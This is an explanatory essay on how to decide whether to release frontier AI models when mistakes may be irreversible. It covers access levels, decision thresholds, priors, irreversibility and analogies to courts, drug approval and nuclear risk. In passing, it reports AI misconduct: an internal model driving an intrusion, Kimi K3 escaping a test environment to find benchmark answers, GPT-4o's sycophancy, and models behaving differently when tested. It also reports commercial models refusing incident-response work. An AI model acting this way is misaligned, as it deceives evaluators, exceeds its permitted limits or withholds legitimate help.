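# Decision standards for approving AI releases when errors may be irreversible

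## The release decision and its two possible errors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Once a developer has trained one, someone must decide who may use it and on what terms. A decision standard for releases sets how sure the decision-maker must be that the model will not cause severe harm, who must show this, and what happens while the evidence is incomplete. The standard matters most when an error is irreversible, meaning impossible or impractical to undo.

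### From internal use to published weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes seven levels of access that developers can allow, from no outside access to publication of the model with its training data and code. Four are enough for most purposes: internal use, access for selected partners, general hosted access, and published weights.

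In internal use, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. Companies often use their strongest models internally first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about how they make decisions about public release. An unreleased model can still cause harm. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was the main driver of an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) traces the intrusion to cybersecurity tests that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

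The next, wider stage of release is access for selected partners. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave a group that included Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, so that defenders of critical software would have a head start on attackers.

General hosted access lets the public use the model while it runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, tighten the safeguards, or cut off a user. A developer can also offer one model at two access levels at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos.

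In the most open kind of release, the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download, copy and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. Not everyone who can download a model can run it, though. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips, which few small organisations own.

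### Who decides, and what they know

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe protective measures for deployment, and nine set out conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. The company itself usually judges whether a model meets those conditions. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In aviation, the US regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

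Governments sometimes intervene in AI releases. Claude Mythos 5, for example, became unavailable under US export controls. According to the notices collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. An executive order of June 2026 also addresses the American government's role.

If somebody sues, a court can also decide. On 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court ordered X and xAI, the companies behind the chatbot Grok, to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands. The applicant was Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The order was a preliminary injunction, which forbids or requires an act until the case is decided.

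A developer about to release a model usually has four kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. Red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker, measures how easily someone can defeat the safeguards. Outside evaluators repeat or extend some of this work. The developer may then combine the results into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

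All four have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. A safety case cannot rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create false confidence about unpredictable, high-impact failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, illustrates the evidence available to whoever decides on a release. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. METR, an outside tester, examined a different matter, the automation of AI research, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment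 of it. Anthropic had found no critical way around Fable's safeguards, but one may still exist.

Reaching a verdict from such findings is largely a matter of judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these documents, complained about this when the next version came out. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold, but asked what test result would have counted as reaching it. He disagreed with Anthropic's reading of the evidence on a threshold for the model's autonomy. He also thought most decisions made this way turn out well.

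### Wrongful release and wrongful delay

A wrongful release is the release of a model that turns out to cause severe harm. Grok's image-editing feature is a clear case. In late 2025 X let its users alter other people's posted photographs with short instructions, and many used the feature to undress the people in them. SpaceDaily reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced restrictions in mid-January 2026. Even if a company switches off a feature quickly, it cannot retrieve the pictures that people have already saved and shared.

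A wrongful delay means withholding or postponing a model that would have been safe to release. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared misuse and withheld the largest version's weights for 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. No severe harm from that version is on record. Whether the delay was wrongful is still debatable, because OpenAI used the time to study how people misused the smaller versions, and nobody could be sure beforehand what it would find.

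Wrongly withholding a model is generally harder to detect than wrongly releasing one. A wrongful release leaves victims and records, but nobody can observe whether a withheld model would have been harmless, and the people who would have benefited seldom know who they are. Wrongful withholding still does harm. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the July 2026 intrusion, the commercial models they turned to refused to process the attackers' commands, so they finished the job with a model running on their own machines. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something comparable elsewhere. Nobody has measured how quickly people find substitutes, but at the illustrative rates Commey uses, well-resourced attackers find one after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so restriction leaves the defenders more than four months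 behind.

A hypothetical example shows the downside of being strict, even if some delay is acceptable. Suppose developers prepare 100 models, 10 of which would cause severe harm if released. A test gives each model a danger score, and the decider withholds every model that scores above a cut-off. The table compares a lenient cut-off with a strict one.

| | 10 models that would cause severe harm | 90 models that would be safe |
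|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Wrongful release: 4 (lenient), 1 (strict) | Correct release: 81 (lenient), 54 (strict) |
| **Withhold** | Correct refusal: 6 (lenient), 9 (strict) | Wrongful delay: 9 (lenient), 36 (strict) |

Moving to the strict cut-off prevents three wrongful releases but causes 27 more wrongful delays. Some safe models score worse on the test than some dangerous ones, so a stricter cut-off holds back more of both. Only a better test can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. If a new test held back 9 of the 10 dangerous models and only 9 of the 90 safe ones, wrongful releases would fall to one, with no more wrongful delays than under the lenient rule.

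The same trade-off occurs on a smaller scale within a released model, where safeguards block or allow each request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. The safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By September, Anthropic had adjusted them to block fewer harmless requests in Fable 5.1, but it kept a wide safety margin because the newer model was better at hacking.

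### Prior, posterior and expected value

In the table, 10 in 100 models are dangerous. A decider who knows only this should put the probability of severe harm from the next such model at 10% before any testing, which is the prior probability. The posterior probability is the revised figure after seeing the evidence. Under the strict cut-off, 55 models pass and one of them is dangerous, so the posterior for a model that passes is 1 in 55, or about 1.8%. Of the 45 that fail, 9 are dangerous, so the posterior for a model that fails is 20%. A model that fails the strict test is still four times as likely to be safe as dangerous, because safe models were nine times as common to begin with.

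Evidence should change the estimated probability of a harm only to the extent that it bears on that harm. An example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, found within days that the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and rolled it back, calling the launch "the wrong call". None of the pre-release tests had measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so good results on them gave little reason to think sycophancy less likely. The testers' unease gave some reason to think something was wrong. OpenAI has since committed to blocking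 launches on such qualitative signals even when user trials look good. In the table's terms, it has moved its cut-off, so it should expect to hold back some harmless updates.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a model has passed the strict test, so that its probability of severe harm is 1 in 55. A wrongful delay counts as a loss of 1 and a correct decision as a loss of 0. If a wrongful release is 20 times as bad as a wrongful delay, releasing has an expected loss of 20 × 1/55, about 0.36, and withholding has one of 54/55, about 0.98, so the decider should release. If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad, the expected loss from releasing rises to about 1.82 and the decider should withhold. For the same model and test result, the decision depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from a wrongful release divided by the loss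 from a wrongful delay.

People making real release decisions have no record of 100 comparable models with known outcomes, so they base their priors on judgment. For some harms, such as people losing control of an AI system, they have almost no history to draw on.

### Three questions, three traditions

Arguments about releases often fail to separate three questions: how likely severe harm is, how bad and lasting it would be, and what to do while that remains unclear. Official language can also blur them. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell how much of the rating reflects estimated probability and how much reflects uncertainty.

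Not knowing the probability of harm also doesn't determine whether to release a model. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. Another company with the same test results might have waited. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

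Statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, combines the probability of harm with its size. A release committee can use it to calculate a decision threshold, the probability of severe harm above which it should refuse release. The threshold depends on the loss ratio, which compares the loss from releasing a harmful system with the loss from withholding a safe one. The method is exact, but committees rarely have the numbers it requires.

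A judge who hears a request for a preliminary injunction must rule before the trial has established the facts, and a wrong ruling may cause irreparable harm, which is harm that a later judgment, usually for money, cannot put right. Courts have long had ways to weigh the strength of an unfinished case against the threat of such harm. They also have rules on the burden of proof, which determine which side must produce evidence and which side loses if there is too little of it. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes the Amsterdam order as one of the first times a judge had ruled on xAI's responsibility for tools that can generate such images, so courts have only recently begun to apply these rules to AI.

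Economists who study irreversible investment consider a company deciding whether to build a factory it could never resell. Even if the factory looks profitable today, the company may do better to wait a year and see what happens to prices, since it can still build then. They call the gain from keeping the choice open its option value. Waiting has this value only if the company is likely to learn something useful in the meantime. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days it could watch real users and still change its mind about releasing the weights. The value of that option depended on how much anyone could learn in that time.

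## Irreversible actions and irreparable harms

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, it gave up the ability to withdraw the model, though this alone harmed nobody. People use "irreversible" for this loss and for any lasting harm that follows, and sometimes for harms that money cannot compensate for and for money already spent. A release committee should distinguish these four things because they call for different responses.

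### Four kinds of irreversibility

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example in AI. Launching a hosted model is reversible because the developer can switch off access.

An irreversible harm is damage that nobody can undo, even if the action that caused it was reversible. Suppose a hosted model gives a user a workable design for a dangerous pathogen. The developer can close the account and shut down the model within an hour, but the user still has the design. An irreversible action also need not cause severe harm. OpenAI can never recall the GPT-2 weights it published, but no severe harm from them is on record.

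Many irreversible harms, but not all, are also irreparable in the courts' sense, meaning that money cannot put them right. If an AI agent's mistake stops a factory for a week, the lost time cannot be recovered, but a payment can cover the lost profit. If an AI system wrongly removes a voter from the register, money cannot replace the vote, but an official can restore the entry before election day. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains that money cannot make up for some losses because people do not value a species, a beach or a friendship in the way they value money. Such things are still not infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a certain amount to protect them. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds a practical difficulty, which is that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. A woman whose photograph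 Grok users digitally undressed may win damages, but a judge can only guess what sum would make up for the harm.

A sunk cost is spending that the spender cannot recover, such as spending on advertising. Spending on office equipment is partly sunk, because the equipment resells for much less than it cost. An AI developer's largest sunk cost may be the computing bill for training. Once the company has paid that bill, it should ignore the cost when deciding whether to release the model, because the money is gone either way.

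Sunstein discusses an environmental case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, observed that officials are less willing to tear down a nearly finished project than to drop one they have only started. A company that has trained a model, announced a release date and signed up customers is under similar pressure to go ahead. A safety review is more likely to change the outcome if it comes before those commitments.

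### The objection that every act is irreversible

Time runs one way, so every act is irreversible in a sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein accepts this and concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. A release described as giving the public access to a model is reversible, because the developer can end that access, but nobody can change the fact that the public used the model in October. If every release is irreversible under some description, the word "irreversible" seems useless for identifying the releases that need more caution.

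Sunstein replies that both the cost of restoring the earlier state and the value of what was lost matter. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. People can replant a forest at great expense, but they cannot bring back those killed by air pollution. The value of what was lost matters because some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are too minor for anyone to propose special precautions against them.

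The reply works, but it makes irreversibility less distinctive than it first seemed. If permanence only makes a harm worse, the committee has already counted it in the loss ratio, and would count it twice by also treating it as a separate reason to refuse. Sunstein finds two concerns that the size of a loss does not capture. Some losses differ in kind from money, and whoever takes an irreversible step loses the flexibility to act on what they learn later, which affects the best time to decide.

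### Keeping decisions correctable

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge was mainly concerned with flexibility. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the dilemma he is best known for. Early in a technology's life, nobody understands its harms well enough to regulate it, because many effects appear only once people deploy it widely. By then it is part of social and economic life and hard to change.

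Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply. He also recommended keeping a wide range of alternatives available.

Hosted access meets this definition only in part, because being able to withdraw a model helps only if the developer learns in time that it should. OpenAI came close to the ideal with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, finding the fault within days and restoring the earlier version. But users noticed that fault and complained. Someone who has obtained a pathogen design will not report it, so the developer may not discover the mistake until the damage is far advanced.

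A hosted model also becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. A developer can take a new model offline quickly, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. But suppose a model has been in service for two years, and hospitals have arranged their record-keeping around it, software companies have built products on it, and some of their staff have lost practice at doing the work unaided. The developer could still withdraw the model, but doing so would cause considerable harm. It would know much more about the model's faults than it did at launch but would find it much harder to act on that knowledge, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. The developer can reduce this harm by keeping an older model in service for customers to fall back on.

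### Kimi K3.1 Pro and removal before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later switch the model off, as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights. British and American government testers had set K3 a simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the strongest earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. Moonshot still released the weights. In August, K3 drew scrutiny again for escaping from a closed test environment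 to look up a benchmark's answers online, but by then Moonshot could no longer recall it.

Moonshot tried to make K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before releasing it. The new model is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training on particular kinds of task. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in post-training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It opened hosted access in late October 2026, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that it planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

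To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. It received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeded if it could make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. The extra training would therefore have added 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

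Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software that seldom gets a security review. The comparison with closed models is weaker than it looks, because their developers can still block attackers or withdraw the models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a better comparison because it is also an open model that nobody can recall. It scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who already has it may gain little from K3.1 Pro.

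Unlike recall, removal before release protects against harm from the first use, in every copy, without anyone having to notice the misuse. This would matter for the pathogen design even on a hosted model, because shutting the model down later would be too late.

It is a poor substitute in other respects. A developer can remove only the dangers it has foreseen, but it can recall a hosted model for any reason, including an unforeseen fault. Removal can also be incomplete, as it was here. K3 could already attack weakly defended companies, and K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks even after the cut. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also train the model further, with security tasks put back in, and the developer could not stop them.

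Removing a dangerous ability could come close to replacing recall if the developer knew which ability was dangerous, the removal brought it below the level at which it could cause severe harm, and outsiders could not cheaply restore it. K3.1 Pro's developer knows that hacking is a dangerous ability, but the model's score of 81% gives little reason to think that its hacking ability is below that level.

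### Irreversible costs of delay

Holding a model back can also do permanent harm. Suppose a model that helps hospitals recognise sepsis earlier would save 50 lives a month. If the model is safe, then during three more months of testing, 150 people would die whom the model could have saved. In terms of the four kinds, the delay is a reversible action that causes an irreversible harm, like the hosted release that revealed a pathogen design.

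Sunstein argues that regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". For example, cutting fossil fuel use to limit climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own. The earlier *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) makes a similar argument against the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which demands regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely. Because inaction creates risks too, the principle forbids every option and gives no guidance.

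A developer that delays a release may also lose its lead to a rival. Customers who switch may never return, and the rival may set technical standards that everyone else has to follow. How much this should count depends on who loses. If the rival's model is equally good and safe, the developer's loss is mostly the rival's gain and the public loses little, but if the rival is less careful, the public may be worse off for years.

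Caution often burdens people who did not choose it. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mainly on the people least able to bear it. In AI, these could be patients in countries with few doctors, for whom a mediocre medical model would be better than what they have now.

The permanence of an open-weight release is sometimes a benefit. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate the July intrusion, the staff could use a model that ran on their own machines and that no developer could switch off. A hospital that runs an open-weight model is similarly protected if a supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt.

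The committee can end a delay at any time, and the losses from the delay stop growing once the model is in use. If published weights turn out to be dangerous, however, the losses may continue for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. That period need not be long, since defenders repair software and better models make old ones obsolete, but the developer cannot control its length.

### A scale for undoing a release

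A committee can grade a proposed release by how quickly, how completely and at what cost someone could undo it. It should grade the release separately for each severe harm it is considering, because a model that is easy to correct for one harm may be impossible to correct for another.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo | Impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed**: time from the first harm to the end of access, including the time to discover the harm | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Access never ends, because copies remain in use |
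| **Completeness**: what remains after access ends | Nothing of importance | Losses that money or repair work can make good | Deaths, or dangerous information in other people's hands |
| **Cost**: what the withdrawal itself does | The developer loses some revenue | Users must rebuild systems they rely on | Withdrawal would cause severe harm of its own |

The committee should let the worst of the three grades, rather than their average, decide how much caution the release needs, because shutting a model down within an hour does nothing about a pathogen design that has already got out. Restricting Grok's image editing cost little, and X acted within weeks, but people had already saved pictures, which puts it in the last column for completeness. Once K3.1 Pro's weights are public, they are in the last column for speed, whatever the harm. A hosted model may start in the first column for cost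 and move to the right as customers come to depend on it, so the committee should repeat the grading after launch.

The committee should also grade the decision to withhold a model. Delaying the sepsis model scores well on speed and cost of reversal, because the developer could release it tomorrow, but it gets the worst possible score on completeness, because patients will have died during the delay. When release and delay could both cause irreparable harm, the committee has to compare the likelihood and size of each loss.

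## The highest acceptable probability of harm

To compare the losses from release and delay, a committee needs to estimate how much good a safe model would do, how much damage an unsafe one would do, and how likely the model is to be unsafe. The first two estimates determine the decision threshold, and the committee then compares the third with it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model, L the loss from releasing an unsafe one, and p the probability that the model is unsafe. Withholding the model counts as zero, so B is also the cost of a wrongful delay. A release brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, which makes its expected value

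(1 − p) × B − p × L

The committee should release only if this is at least zero, so p × L must not exceed (1 − p) × B. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + L) ≤ B, and therefore

p ≤ B / (B + L)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by B gives 1 / (1 + L/B), where L/B is the loss ratio. If the committee can estimate that ratio, it can find the threshold without assigning a value to either outcome.

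Suppose a safe release is worth 100 units (B), an unsafe one causes a loss of 1,000 (L), and the committee puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 5% (p). The threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. Since 5% is below the threshold, releasing the model has a positive expected value of 95 − 50 = 45 units. In the table, B stays at 100 and p at 5%, and only L changes.

| Loss from an unsafe release (L) | Decision threshold | Expected value of releasing at p = 5% |
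|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 45 |
| 1,900 | 5% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | −405 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | −4,905 |

When L is much larger than B, the threshold is close to B/L, so multiplying the loss by ten divides the acceptable probability by about ten. The table also shows that committee members who disagree about whether L is 1,000 or 1,500 don't need to settle the question, because the decision changes only at 1,900.

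All three numbers describe what the release would add to the present situation, in which attackers already have dangerous models. The calculation compares releasing now with never releasing, but waiting to learn more may be worth more than 45.

### Kaplan's formula for legal proof

The American law professor John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". He argued that the proof a jury requires should depend on how bad it would be to convict an innocent person and how bad it would be to acquit a guilty one. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, the jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If withholding a model takes the place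 of convicting a defendant, Dg becomes L, Di becomes B, and the two formulas are identical.

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%. In the worked example, wrongly approving a release is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing one, so a 9.1% probability of harm is enough to refuse. Where the two mistakes are equally bad, as people often assume in civil cases, the threshold is 50%. American judges have since used a formula of the same form for preliminary injunctions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the rule for AI deployment and works through a loss ratio of 100, for which the threshold is just under 1%. A regulator who starts from even odds would then need test results strong enough to shift the odds a hundredfold towards safety.

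Lawyers have resisted this way of thinking. The law professor Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) concluded that mathematical methods are much less useful in trials than their supporters believe, and that they conflict with other values a trial should protect. The economist Roger Koppl's *Comment on Laudan* (2018) criticises a proposal to convict repeat felons on weaker proof, when the probability of guilt is roughly 70%. A jury that already thought a repeat felon more than 70% likely to be guilty might convict even if the rest of the evidence pointed towards innocence. The police would also have more reason to blame past offenders for unsolved crimes.

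A release committee can end up in the same position as Koppl's jury. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability of harm and sees a test result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The probability falls to about 11%, still above the 9.1% limit, so the committee refuses the model even though the result was evidence of safety. This would be unjust to a defendant, who has a right to a verdict on the evidence in the case. A model has no such right, so the objection is weaker here. Koppl's worry about incentives still applies, because developers who know the rule will try to influence the estimates used in it.

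### Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators face the same two errors, and they have far better data on the losses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) customarily requires trials designed so that a drug that does not work has at most a 2.5% chance of approval. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what error rate would do patients the least harm overall, using a method from Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same title.

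They assumed that a new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and considered the two equally likely before the trial. They used national data on death and disability to estimate the harm per patient from each error, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug does 0.07 of harm, the average burden of adverse effects from medical treatment. Rejecting a drug that works does as much harm as the disease itself, which ranges from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. They also counted the harm from the trial. A larger trial leads to fewer errors, but it exposes more participants to a drug that may be useless and keeps a good drug from everyone else for longer. They then searched for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

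| Disease | Severity | Best rate of approving useless drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the working paper, the best rate is above the customary 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases it covers. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the conclusion barely changed.

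These percentages are error rates, the chance that a useless drug passes its trial. A decision threshold is instead the highest acceptable probability that the drug under review is useless. Putting the study's figures for B and L into B/(B + L) gives a threshold of about 91% for pancreatic cancer (0.71/0.78) and 42% for prostate cancer (0.05/0.12). The threshold is higher for pancreatic cancer because a patient who will soon die without treatment loses little by trying a drug that probably does nothing.

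The study shows that a committee can apply the rule with real data, and that a single standard for every product is too strict for some and too lax for others. Its exact figures depend on strong assumptions, especially that every drug has the same side effects. A committee reviewing AI releases would have to use judgment in place of the trial data and disability statistics.

The FDA moved a little in this direction with its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, report that the agency no longer insists on a fixed rate of false approvals when a company brings in substantial evidence from outside the trial. The company may instead propose a criterion that weighs benefits against risks. A post on Gelman's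 blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), welcomes the change but notes that the draft has only a short, generic passage on weighing the two errors. The three statisticians warn that a company might slip in optimistic assumptions, and they want the company and the FDA to agree on the criterion before the trial.

### Fixed ceilings on risk

A regulator can set a fixed limit on risk and refuse anything above it, however large the benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

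A 1% ceiling would require the committee in the worked example to refuse a release that has a value of 45 under the formula. The committee might still want the ceiling, because a company that has already paid for training has strong reasons to decide, once it sees the test results, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a ceiling in advance makes this harder. The company can still understate the risk, so they suggest using outside assessors and dividing the risk estimate into parts. For example, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps an attacker plan a biological weapon, and another how much it helps the attacker obtain the materials.

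A regulator should weigh the benefits when setting a ceiling on the probability of harm. The ceiling is then a cost-benefit calculation that the regulator makes once for a whole class of products. This protects release decisions from last-minute pressure, but it puts a model that detects sepsis under the same limit as one that edits photographs.

Regulators' ceilings also vary widely. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across the industries and countries in one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Some regulators are especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowers the acceptable probability a hundredfold. The threshold formula would lower it only about tenfold, unless the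 committee judged a hundred deaths in one accident to be a hundred times as bad as ten.

Whoever sets a ceiling must also state which harms it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, but later replaced this with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI committee that allowed a 9.1% probability each for biological, cyber and loss-of-control harms could accept a total of about 27%.

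The best-known limit on the acceptable probability of a global catastrophe comes from the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed project leader Arthur Compton for a magazine article in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no number and sets a stricter condition, that the physicists had to reach a firm conclusion that a bomb could not explode the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible. The three-in-a-million figure is therefore weak evidence of how the project made its decision.

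The limit of three in a million is still useful as an illustration. In the threshold formula, it corresponds to a loss ratio of about 333,000. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a risk at the limit would have meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting later generations. Someone who thought the bomb would shorten the war could defend that risk, unless they also counted all future people.

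### Probabilities that nobody can estimate

The formula's result is only as reliable as the estimate of p. Koessler and colleagues explain that estimating risk is hard for AI because there have been few past incidents and it is poorly understood why models fail. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical decisions, and that a single risk score can create a false sense of precision. For example, a committee that estimates p at 5% may have no better grounds for that figure than for 1% or 20%.

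A committee that accepts B = 100 and L = 1,000 and then releases the model is acting as if the probability of harm were at most 9.1%, even if it never estimated that probability. It can at least check whether all the estimates it takes seriously fall on the same side of that threshold. Estimates from 1% to 6% all fall below it, so the committee can release the model without choosing among them. If the estimates range from 2% to 30%, it needs better evidence or a less risky form of release.

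Some decision theorists would average the estimates instead. Giving 2% and 30% equal weight produces an average of 16%, which would mean refusing approval. Others distrust averages of guesses and prefer robust decision making, a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures and looks for an option that does acceptably in most. Ziosi and colleagues say that nobody has properly tested whether such methods suit frontier AI.

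Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies use risk ceilings to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra protections. Companies would rely mainly on these thresholds because tests can measure ability more reliably than risk. The risk estimate would inform the decision but not settle it. The paper also recommends a margin of safety, larger for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. If the committee allowed for the true risk being twice the estimate, it would approve a release only when the estimate was below about 4.5%, and the model in the worked example would narrowly fail.

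That margin should cover errors in the estimate, not the permanence of the harm, which L already includes.

### Losses with no upper bound

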